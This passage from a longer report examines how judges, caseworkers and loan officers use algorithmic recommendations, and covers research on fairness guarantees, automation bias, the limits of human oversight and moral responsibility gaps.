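Judges' discretion also protected young people. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for having been in prison or jail five times. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, and they often continued to do so. After the score was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points. Requiring judges to follow the recommendations would therefore have hurt young defendants, and might also have slightly widened racial disparities. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again report that the score brought no detectable gain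 in public safety or fall in incarceration.

In Kentucky, the disparity came mostly from differences between judges. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Judges already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that 90% of cases in the months before the law had such a rating, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32% of them.

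The recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to release these defendants without money bail, even though it added no information about anyone's risk. Albright argues that this happened because a judge who follows an official recommendation gets less blame if a released defendant commits another crime. But Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who served populations with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation.

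This can happen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. In two invented counties, judges at first release 30% of defendants without money bail. The first county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judge raises the rate to 50% for everyone. The second has 500 of each, and its judge raises the rate to only 35%. Across both counties, 45% of white defendants and 37.5% of Black defendants now avoid money bail, although there was no gap before. An auditor who checked each courtroom separately would find no unequal treatment.

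### Child-protection workers

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, discretion worked in the other direction. Workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from a system called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that workers reduced the racial disparity that the tool would have produced by itself. The county then pointed out problems with the data and supplied a corrected set, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work. These are the shares of children whose reports led to an investigation, leaving out cases where workers had no choice:

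| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Workers with the tool had a much smaller gap than the tool would have had alone, but the gap had been almost as small before the county introduced the tool. The records are good evidence that workers prevented the tool from making disparities worse, but not that workers were much fairer with the tool than without it. A difference of 0.7 points between two periods could easily have other causes.

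The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is better. They add that accuracy is hard to judge here anyway, because they check the tool's predictions against whether a child later enters foster care, which an investigation can itself affect, and because workers are not trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

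A more recent study, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025, revised February 2026), provides stronger evidence because it used random assignment. The trial included 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers decided which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. They saw no score for the other families.

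Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that improvement was statistically significant. Workers seem to have become better at recognising which children were in danger. They did not investigate more families overall or simply pick the families with high scores.

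The results on race are encouraging but much less certain. Without the score, workers investigated Black children at nearly twice the rate of other children, even after allowing for differences in risk. With the score, the rate for Black children with below-average risk fell to about the same level as for other low-risk children. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the estimates are imprecise. Grimon and Mills also calculate that workers with the score did better on both child safety and equity than the score would have done alone. They had to simulate this comparison because legal and practical constraints prevented them from letting the algorithm decide by itself.

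### Why the results differ

It matters how unequal the algorithm is compared with the people using it. If they follow it equally often in both groups, and their departures from it are otherwise random, the final gap is a weighted average:

final gap = f × algorithm's gap + (1 − f) × people's own gap

where f is the share of cases in which they follow it. In Allegheny County, following the tool at random in half of all cases would have led to a gap of about 13 points, midway between 7.8 and 17.9. The actual gap was 7.1, so workers must have chosen well when to depart from the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, likewise found no racial difference in how willing workers were to follow it that would have compounded past injustices. In the Virginia courts where disparities grew, judges also departed from the score, but they gave more of the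 benefit to white defendants.

The child-protection workers also had useful information that the algorithm lacked. In Colorado, the score was based mainly on a family's history with the agency and did not include the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Workers could therefore respond to a low score by asking what had changed, and they still had to judge whether the latest report was serious when the score was high. They were trained on these limits and had to decide unanimously. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams. Judges decide alone, and if Albright is right, some were responding to the risk of blame as well as the risk a defendant posed.

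Any of these differences might explain why discretion helped in one place and hurt in another, but no study has varied them one at a time across courts and child-protection agencies. An organisation that introduces an algorithm usually can't tell in advance which pattern its staff will follow. Recommendations that are safe under every pattern would therefore be useful.

### Recommendations that cannot widen the gap

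In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) work out when an algorithm can be guaranteed not to increase unfairness compared with the operator deciding alone, whichever recommendations she follows. They measure unfairness by the gap in equal opportunity between two groups, and call an algorithm that meets this guarantee compliance-robustly fair.

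Suppose an operator approves 80% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B, a gap of 20 points. One algorithm would approve 90% of qualified people in both groups and another would approve 70%, so each is perfectly fair by this measure when used alone. The table shows the approval rates for A and B, and the gap, when the operator follows the algorithm for some groups and uses her own judgement for the rest.

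| Operator follows the algorithm for | Algorithm approving 90% of both | Algorithm approving 70% of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80%, 60%: 20 points | 80%, 60%: 20 points |
| Group A only | 90%, 60%: 30 points | 70%, 60%: 10 points |
| Group B only | 80%, 90%: 10 points | 80%, 70%: 10 points |
| Everyone | 90%, 90%: no gap | 70%, 70%: no gap |

An operator who accepts the 90% algorithm's generous recommendations for group A but not for group B widens the gap in approvals between the groups. She can't do this with the 70% algorithm, because following it can only lower her approvals in group A and raise them in group B.

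The theorem of Ge and colleagues makes this precise. Where A is the group that the operator favours, an algorithm is safe under every pattern of following if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Its own gap is no larger than the operator's: gap(algorithm) ≤ gap(operator).
2. It approves every type of applicant in group B at least as often as the operator would: P(algorithm approves | type, B) ≥ P(operator approves | type, B).
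3. It approves every type of applicant in group A no more often than the operator would: P(algorithm approves | type, A) ≤ P(operator approves | type, A).

A type is a combination of characteristics such as education and past defaults. Under the last two conditions, following a recommendation can only raise B's approval rate, lower A's, or leave both unchanged, so it cannot increase A's lead. Following the recommendations could reverse the lead, for example if the algorithm approved 95% of group B and 50% of group A, so the algorithm's own gap also needs a limit. But if the algorithm is stricter than the operator on even one type of applicant in B, or more generous on one type in A, she could widen the gap by following it for that type alone.

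Averages can easily hide this. Say half of the qualified people in group B have salaried jobs and half are self-employed, and the operator approves 80% of the salaried and 40% of the self-employed. Her average is 60%, as before. An algorithm that approves 70% of each seems to treat group B better than she does. But if she follows it only for salaried people in B, her approval rate for them falls from 80% to 70%, the average for B drops to 55%, and the gap grows from 20 to 25 points. So the 70% algorithm in the table is safe only if the conditions hold within each type as well as on average. The types also need to cover whatever the operator reacts to. If she responds to an applicant's accent and the model has no record of it, the guarantee may not hold.

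The guarantee still holds if the operator follows the algorithm at random, or settles on something between its recommendation and her own view. But the result may be unfair, since she can ignore the advice and keep her gap of 20 points. If she already treats both groups equally, the only safe algorithm is one that copies her decisions, because any other could create a gap if she followed it for one group only.

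Kentucky's bail recommendation did not meet the third condition. It was more lenient than judges were being towards low- and moderate-risk defendants of either race, so judges could widen the racial gap by following it more often in places where more of the defendants were white. Defendants with the same score got the same recommendation, but the result was still unequal because a lenient recommendation helps a defendant only if the judge follows it.

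### The price of the guarantee

Choosing the 70% algorithm over the 90% one to guard against selective use means giving up as many as 400 approvals of qualified people, if each group has 1,000 of them. The operator alone approves 800 in A and 600 in B. If she always followed the 70% algorithm, she would approve 700 in each, so 100 qualified people in A would lose out and 100 in B would gain. If she always followed the 90% algorithm, she would approve 900 in each.

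But the theorem does not always require taking anything away from group A. An algorithm that approved 80% of both groups would also be safe, provided the conditions held for every type. The bank discussed earlier, for example, could either lower B's cut-off or raise A's. If the loan officer by herself would have applied one cut-off to everyone, lowering B's leaves the recommendations for A unchanged at every score and can only help B. Raising A's cut-off also passes the test, because the theorem protects only against a wider gap, not against closing the gap at group A's expense. The theorem does rule out recommending more approvals in group A, even where the operator has been wrongly rejecting good applicants there.

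Ge and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to design an algorithm that is safe in this sense, fair on its own, and at least as accurate as the operator. Their proof uses a simple case in which the groups are the same size, 90% of applicants in A are qualified but only 10% in B, and nothing else is known about the applicants. The operator gives people in A a 90% chance of approval and people in B a 5% chance. Accuracy here depends on the error, which is the average squared difference between a person's chance of approval and the right answer (1 for a qualified person and 0 for anyone else). The operator's error is about 0.091. An algorithm that is fair on its own has to give qualified people in both groups the same chance, which here means giving everyone the same chance. The lowest error it can achieve is 0.25, when that chance is 50%.

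An algorithm that gave people in A a 90% chance and people in B a 10% chance would be slightly more accurate than the operator, with an error of 0.090. It would also be safe, and would reduce the gap from 85 points to 80 if she followed it. But anyone who tested the algorithm without the operator would find it very unfair. Ge and colleagues conclude that it may be better not to insist that the algorithm be fair on its own if the aim is to make the joint decisions fairer and more accurate.

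They also show that all three properties are compatible if the most accurate algorithm is fair and safe advice can correct the operator's mistakes. The bank's lower cut-off for B achieves all three as well, if accuracy means the number of correct decisions.

To see how much this matters in practice, Ge and colleagues returned to the Virginia sentencing records and simulated the effect of different algorithms on 170 judges. With an algorithm that satisfied equal opportunity on its own, decisions became fairer on average, but 14% of judges became less fair than without it, and 27% became less accurate. With the most accurate algorithm, 54% of judges became less fair. With algorithms built to meet the three conditions, only two judges became less fair, and the change was negligible.

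As in the 90% example, the judges whose fairness suffered most followed lenient recommendations more often for white defendants. The simulation assumes that judges would follow a new algorithm as they followed the old one, which they might not. It also relies on models of what each judge would have done alone. By these estimates, the tool that Virginia actually used made nearly every judge less fair, whereas Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in racial disparities statewide. The two studies measure different things, since Ge and colleagues look at leniency towards people who did not reoffend.

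### What a provider can claim

Suppose the software company tells the bank its tool is fair because it recommends approving 90% of good borrowers in both groups. The claim may be true of the recommendations, but it is true of the bank's decisions only if the loan officers follow the tool closely enough in both groups, and the company can't know that they will.

The company could instead promise that the tool won't make decisions less fair, but it would need to know how the officers decided before they had the tool. The 70% algorithm is safe for an officer who approves 80% of qualified people in group A and 60% in group B. Her colleague approves 85% and 75%. If he follows the algorithm only for group B, he approves 85% and 70%, and his gap grows from 10 points to 15. Ge and colleagues dealt with this by building a separate algorithm for each judge. A company that sells one product to many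 banks would need past decisions from all of them, and only the banks have those records.

Even with the records, the company would have to estimate what each officer would have done, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. If the estimated chance of approval could be off by up to 2 percentage points for any type of applicant, the gap could still widen by up to 8 points, because the possible error counts four times in the proof.

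To find out whether its decisions have become fairer, a bank therefore needs the approval rates of qualified people in each group before and after it introduced the tool, and how often officers followed the recommendations in each group. It should also be careful about requiring the company's algorithm to pass a test of equal opportunity. An algorithm that approved 78% of qualified people in group A and 65% in group B would fail that test, and a purchasing department might reject it. Yet if it met the conditions for every type of applicant, it could never widen the first officer's gap of 20 points. The algorithm that approves 90% of both groups would pass the test but could widen her gap to 30 points.

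## Checking whether operators catch unfair recommendations

A bank can find out whether its lending became fairer after it introduced a tool by comparing its decisions from before and after. It still won't know whether the loan officer would notice if the tool began to recommend unfair rejections, even though she is often there to catch them. Much of what psychologists know about this kind of checking comes from studies of pilots and air traffic controllers.

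### From cockpits to loan files

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

In one study, pilots received false alerts to shut down an engine, and all of them shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the engine's power to idle. An organisation should therefore be wary of just asking its operators whether they would catch a bad recommendation. Operators can also miss a problem when a tool fails to flag it. In a 2005 simulation, air traffic controllers had a device that warned them several minutes ahead if two aircraft were going to come too close. When it failed near the end of the exercise, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they did the whole job by hand.

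A loan officer makes an error of commission if she signs a rejection even though a payslip in the file contradicts the income the software used. If the bank sends her only the files that the software flags, she makes an error of omission whenever the software assesses an applicant wrongly and doesn't flag the file. Errors of omission seem harder to prevent because nothing draws her attention to them. Training about automation bias has reduced errors of commission, but the evidence on whether it reduces errors of omission is mixed.

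Researchers have proposed several causes. One is limited attention. People tend to save effort, and they have little reason to look closely when a system is usually right. If one recommendation in 200 is unfair, an officer who reviews 40 files a day meets about one such case a week. Another cause is trust, since people may believe that the system analyses the evidence better than they can. That trust drops sharply after a visible failure and recovers slowly, so the same officer might check too little before the failure and reject good advice after it. People also tend to stay close to the first number or suggestion they see. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024) gives this tendency as a reason why advice affects people even when they do think about it.

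*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased reliance on automated advice. People also put in less effort when they share a task with a colleague or a machine. Adding a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce automation bias in pilots, so having two bank officers sign each file may not solve the problem. Making people answer for their decisions has worked better in some experiments.

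Decisions about people are harder to check than decisions in flying. A pilot can eventually find out whether the engine had a fault, but the loan officer never learns whether someone she rejected would have repaid. Whether a recommendation was unfair also depends partly on which measure of fairness is used, and she may need to see hundreds of files before a pattern appears.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

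Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest experiments on whether professionals correct a discriminatory system (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Most of the research team works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. To measure how well each would do in a job, they had the applicants add up sets of four numbers for five minutes. To measure who would repay a loan, they lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let them choose how much to return. On average, the applicants got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

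The team then trained models to predict who would score in the top 30%. A "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit, but dropped it because they could not get satisfactory results when protecting gender and nationality at the same time. As Hardt and colleagues explained, other facts can still reveal someone's group after such a removal, so "fair" here means only that the model did not use gender or nationality directly.

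Removing the columns reduced accuracy from 0.917 to 0.845 for lending and from 0.913 to 0.845 for hiring. In lending, the share of wrong predictions almost doubled, from about 8% to 15.5%. The researchers did not set aside data for a final test, so all four accuracy figures may be too high.

The main experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the same two countries. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw advice from the fair system and 477 saw advice from the generic one. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their payment depended on how many sums one of their hires had got right or how much one of their borrowers had returned, so they had a financial reason to choose well.

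Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and what kind of applicant they preferred. Those with a system also learned how it worked. Users of the generic system got a clearer warning than most real operators get. The researchers told them that the system took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so users could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female".

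The warning did not make participants more sceptical of the generic system. Gaudeul and colleagues found that people followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often, but did not follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more with a system than without one.

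The advice had little influence on any single choice, but it changed the overall results. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system, which strongly favoured men, participants discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias by nationality, while the generic one pushed choices against Italian applicants.

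Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, to the same extent whether they had the fair system, the generic one or none. Some researchers had feared that prejudiced operators would use neutral advice as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. That did not happen here, but the fair advice did not reduce the effect of participants' preferences either.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest another reason why they might let unfair recommendations pass. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. If a bank can make more money by raising group A's cut-off than by lowering group B's, an officer with this view might notice the unfairness and still sign off on the recommendation.

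### Too much trust or too little?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, because they rejected so much advice that would have earned them money. By the standard of fairness, however, the same participants relied too much on the generic system, since any influence from discriminatory advice was harmful. The diagnosis therefore depends partly on whether reliance is judged by profit or fairness.

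This experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so the participants may simply give little weight to anyone's advice. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* (2022) likewise suggests algorithm aversion to explain why participants in a hiring experiment were less likely to choose "foreign-race" candidates when the system recommended them.

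Selective adherence could reconcile these findings with research on automation bias. Participants would seem to show automation bias in an experiment where most of the advice fits their beliefs, and aversion where most of it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work Gaudeul and colleagues draw on, tested this with predictions about teachers' performance. They found no automation bias when other evidence contradicted the prediction. But participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert, so the problem may have more to do with advice in general than with software. They did not find selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over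 discrimination in childcare benefits.

The Joint Research Centre team similarly says that its participants overrode the fair system to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic one more often when it agreed with them. But this pattern can appear even if people give all advice the same weight. Suppose two operators each choose the German applicant in 60% of pairs without advice. The first moves 5 percentage points towards whichever applicant the advice favours. The second moves 10 points towards the German applicant when the advice favours that applicant, and ignores the advice otherwise.

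| Advice favours | Equal weight: chooses the German | Equal weight: follows the advice | Selective: chooses the German | Selective: follows the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60% | – | 60% | – |
| The German | 65% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| The Italian | 55% | 45% | 60% | 40% |

Both operators follow advice more often when they agree with it, but only one treats it selectively. If the advice favours each nationality equally often, the operator who gives all advice equal weight still chooses the German 60% of the time. The selective operator's rate rises to 65%, so her preference has more influence than it did without advice. In the experiment, preferences had no more influence with advice than without it, which looks more like equal weight. The study is therefore weaker evidence for selective adherence than its conclusion suggests.

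Records of how often a bank's officers agree with the software don't show whether the officers judged the files themselves or deferred to the recommendation. The bank could find out by having officers decide a random sample of files before they see the recommendation.

### Hiring advice that people copied

People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 528 people, recruited online in the United States, to choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each job. Four of the candidates had similarly good CVs. Two of these were white and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so that the researchers could discard answers from people who weren't paying attention.

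The recommendations were simulated. In the moderate version, the researchers matched the bias to what they had measured when real language models ranked similar CVs, or reversed it. In the strong version, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| Advice | Advice favouring white candidates | Participants choosing mostly white candidates |
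|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strong bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Strong bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, but they copied the bias almost exactly when the advice was moderately biased. They resisted only the strongest bias, and only slightly.

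These results don't fit selective adherence well. If people followed only advice that matched their stereotypes, recommendations for white candidates in high-status jobs would have influenced them more than recommendations against those candidates, but the two had about the same effect. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant even showed the opposite pattern. Strong advice that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by only 4% on average, while strong advice that contradicted those stereotypes changed them by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to spot.

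People seem to rely less on biased recommendations once they notice the bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports this effect in a hiring experiment with 260 participants, about 60% of whom did not notice the bias.

The results may differ from those of the European experiment because the tasks differed. When candidates are equally qualified, following the advice is a reasonable way to break a tie and does the employer no harm. The bias becomes visible only over several choices, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had other reasons to prefer someone. They also knew what the system took into account. Participants in the American study were not professional recruiters, some of whom might be harder to influence, although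 hiring experience did not seem to matter.

Wilson and colleagues also tried an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Choices were up to 13% less stereotypical when participants took the test before the hiring task. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the result is worth researching further but doesn't yet justify buying a training course.

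### Telling operators about the bias

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether showing people bias helps them catch it. They asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data on reoffending. The researchers gave Black and white candidates, and men and women, the same range of criminal histories, so different records could not justify treating the groups differently.

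Every participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's ethnic bias. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed and which facts about a candidate contributed to it. The researchers simulated the system rather than using a real model. They balanced the recommendations so that half were right, and used random numbers to generate the charts.

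For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap between the groups, ignoring its direction. They report that the gaps were significantly smaller with the charts than when people decided alone. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and this could explain the result, because chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. With only four Black and four white candidates, a single different decision changes the gap by 25 percentage points. The last row of the table shows the average gap expected from someone who tossed a coin for every candidate and so treated everyone alike.

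| | Alone, 8 decisions | Recommendations, 16 decisions | Recommendations and charts, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in accuracy | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Racial gap in parole denials | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Gap in denials expected from coin tosses | 27.3 points | 19.6 points | 14.0 points |

Coin tosses would produce almost exactly the reported gaps in denials. Daish and colleagues write that a simulation they ran beforehand showed that the different numbers of decisions did not matter significantly, but this calculation suggests that they did. The results are therefore not good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle this fairly cheaply.

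Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with 59% of the recommendations without charts and 57% with them. This difference was not statistically significant, so the charts did not measurably reduce automation bias. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also rated the system as harder to use. Even a clear effect would have needed confirmation with experienced parole officers and a real model, since operators may react differently to advice that is usually right.

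Ordinary explanations, which show why a system made a recommendation, have also helped less than hoped. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports that they did not offset the harm from wrong advice in a personnel selection task. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see exactly how gender affected each grade, but the discriminatory advice still influenced them.

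### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many governments count on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for it and argues that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies require. Green also argues that, by relying on this checking, the policies legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them.

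Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a model that wrongly flags some families for fraud. Critics object, and the agency promises that a caseworker will review every flag. The model may be approved because of that promise. If the caseworker then misses most of the errors, her review does little to protect families, but the agency still has a model it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon. It can also blame the caseworker when a case goes wrong. Green describes the result as a false sense of security that lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

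This can happen even when the caseworker is careful. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the related irony that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

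Human review sometimes works, as it seems to have done among the child-protection workers in Allegheny County and Colorado. Despite their own results, Wilson and colleagues do not recommend removing people from hiring decisions, because people are flexible, can answer for their decisions and can make moral judgements. An agency that drops human review might also keep the faulty model and lose the few corrections reviewers make.

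Green doubts that improving oversight will be enough and proposes putting more of the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal. Well-designed oversight would still be possible, since an agency with evidence like Colorado's could present it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who has to prove what. Discriminatory advice easily influenced professionals who had been explicitly warned, so it seems right to ask an agency for evidence before it relies on its staff to catch unfair recommendations. A small organisation might not be able to afford a trial, though it could start with a few prepared cases.

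### Conditions for effective oversight

What would an organisation have to provide? Sterz and colleagues, whose account Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can intervene to reduce the risk. The loan officer can reverse a rejection, but she can't change a cut-off that treats a whole group unfairly.
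- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a problem and deal with it. For a gap between groups, she would need to see totals as well as individual files.
- **Self-control:** she is in command of her own actions, and not exhausted, for example. A target of 100 files a day could undermine this.
- **Fitting intentions:** she is motivated to do the job properly. An officer who thinks her role is to protect the bank's profits may not be.

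An organisation has to meet all four conditions. An override button is of little use if the officer can't tell when to use it, and better information won't help her much if her manager criticises every override.

In workshops, Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline cases. At the bank, the officer could similarly spend most of their time on applicants who score close to the cut-off. The workshops recorded what participants thought of each approach, so an organisation would still have to find out which one catches more errors.

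The participants also wanted to know what their role was. The European professionals similarly asked for guidance on when to override, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people should base overrides on things that only a person can judge, and that someone should review the overrides for bias. For example, a loan officer might record that she reversed a rejection because an employer's letter explained a gap in the applicant's income. If she wrote only that she had a good feeling about him, the reviewer would have reason to look more closely at her other overrides. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that operators should see data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

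An organisation can test some of its operators by mixing prepared files with known errors into their normal work. Suppose a bank adds 40 fictional applications that the software unfairly rejects to 960 applications with sound recommendations. Two officers each review all 1,000 and override 40. One catches 30 of the unfair rejections and wrongly reverses 10 sound recommendations. The other overrides at random and would be expected to catch only one or two unfair rejections. Both have an override rate of 4%, so a manager who looked only at that rate would think they were equally good.

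If an officer catches 12 out of 20 prepared files, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%, which is too wide a range to judge her individually. If a whole department catches 120 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 53% to 67%, provided the officers are fairly similar. The bank could then compare the department's catch rate under different workloads, or before and after training.

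Prepared files can only contain unfairness that is visible in a single case. To test whether anyone would notice a gap between groups, the bank would have to give a practice report containing such a gap to the person who reads the totals.

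## Working out who is morally responsible for an unfair result

Someone at the bank could deserve blame for a gap between groups even if nobody there would notice it. Most philosophers, like Porter and colleagues, hold a person morally responsible only if she could have changed the result and knew, or should have known, what might happen.

People in an organisation often know about an unfair result or can do something about it, but not both. The loan officer can reverse a rejection but doesn't know that the software turns away too many good borrowers from group B. An analyst who sees the totals knows this but can't change a cut-off. If everyone is in a position like this, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

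### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, gave this problem its name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote about machines that go on learning after people start to use them. The argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
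2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so an operator who follows it knows what she is doing and is responsible for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use. Its makers can't read those rules in a neural network, and they can't remove every mistake beforehand, because the machine learns partly by trying things that fail.
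4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either. It may have more information than the operator or work too fast, or its owner may have bought it because no expert was available.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. He misses an important meeting, but nobody programmed the lift to do this and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias thinks that giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to face this gap in responsibility.

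The bank's correction doesn't fit the third step, because its cut-offs stay at 600 and 570 until somebody changes them. A more advanced tool might reset them every week using the latest repayments. No employee would have chosen the figure that led to a particular rejection, but somebody would still have chosen to let the cut-offs move, and could have set limits. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate point. The decision to sell or use a fairness tool is often the one that matters most.

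The argument is also weaker for unfairness between groups than for single mistakes. Matthias considers the reply that makers can predict a learning machine's performance statistically, but rejects it because a statistic can't guarantee that any one lift will work properly. A gap in approval rates, however, is itself a statistic, so the bank can monitor it even though it may not be able to predict which good borrower the software will reject next. It can count the rejections in each group and stop using the tool if the gap grows. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), Johannes Himmelreich makes a related point about autonomous weapons, that a commander who can't control a particular harm may still control the risk of it.

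### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that even a system that doesn't learn can produce them.

Matthias described the **culpability gap**, where people are wronged but nobody can legitimately be blamed. Suppose the software company tests its correction properly, the bank installs it as instructed, and a credit agency changes how it records late rent. Together, these actions cause the bank to reject more good borrowers in group B, though none of the three organisations could reasonably have foreseen it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Large bureaucracies produced such cases long before AI, but software that nobody fully understands makes the problem worse.

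In a **moral accountability gap**, people become less able to explain their actions to each other. A loan officer who can't tell why the software scored an applicant at 560 can't really say why she agreed with it. The engineers may also struggle to explain their actions to each other if they never discuss what the correction is for.

A **public accountability gap** arises when public bodies can't explain and justify their decisions to citizens. A welfare agency might buy a fraud model that equalises false alarms between nationalities but not between men and women. If a parliamentary committee asks why, the caseworkers won't know, and the contractor that made the choice may refuse to disclose its reasons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that automation has moved much of the discretion in public agencies from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

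An **active responsibility gap** arises when people don't recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. One data scientist might think her job ends when the model passes the equal opportunity test. Another might know that raising group A's cut-off turns away good borrowers without any benefit, but be too afraid to challenge the finance department.

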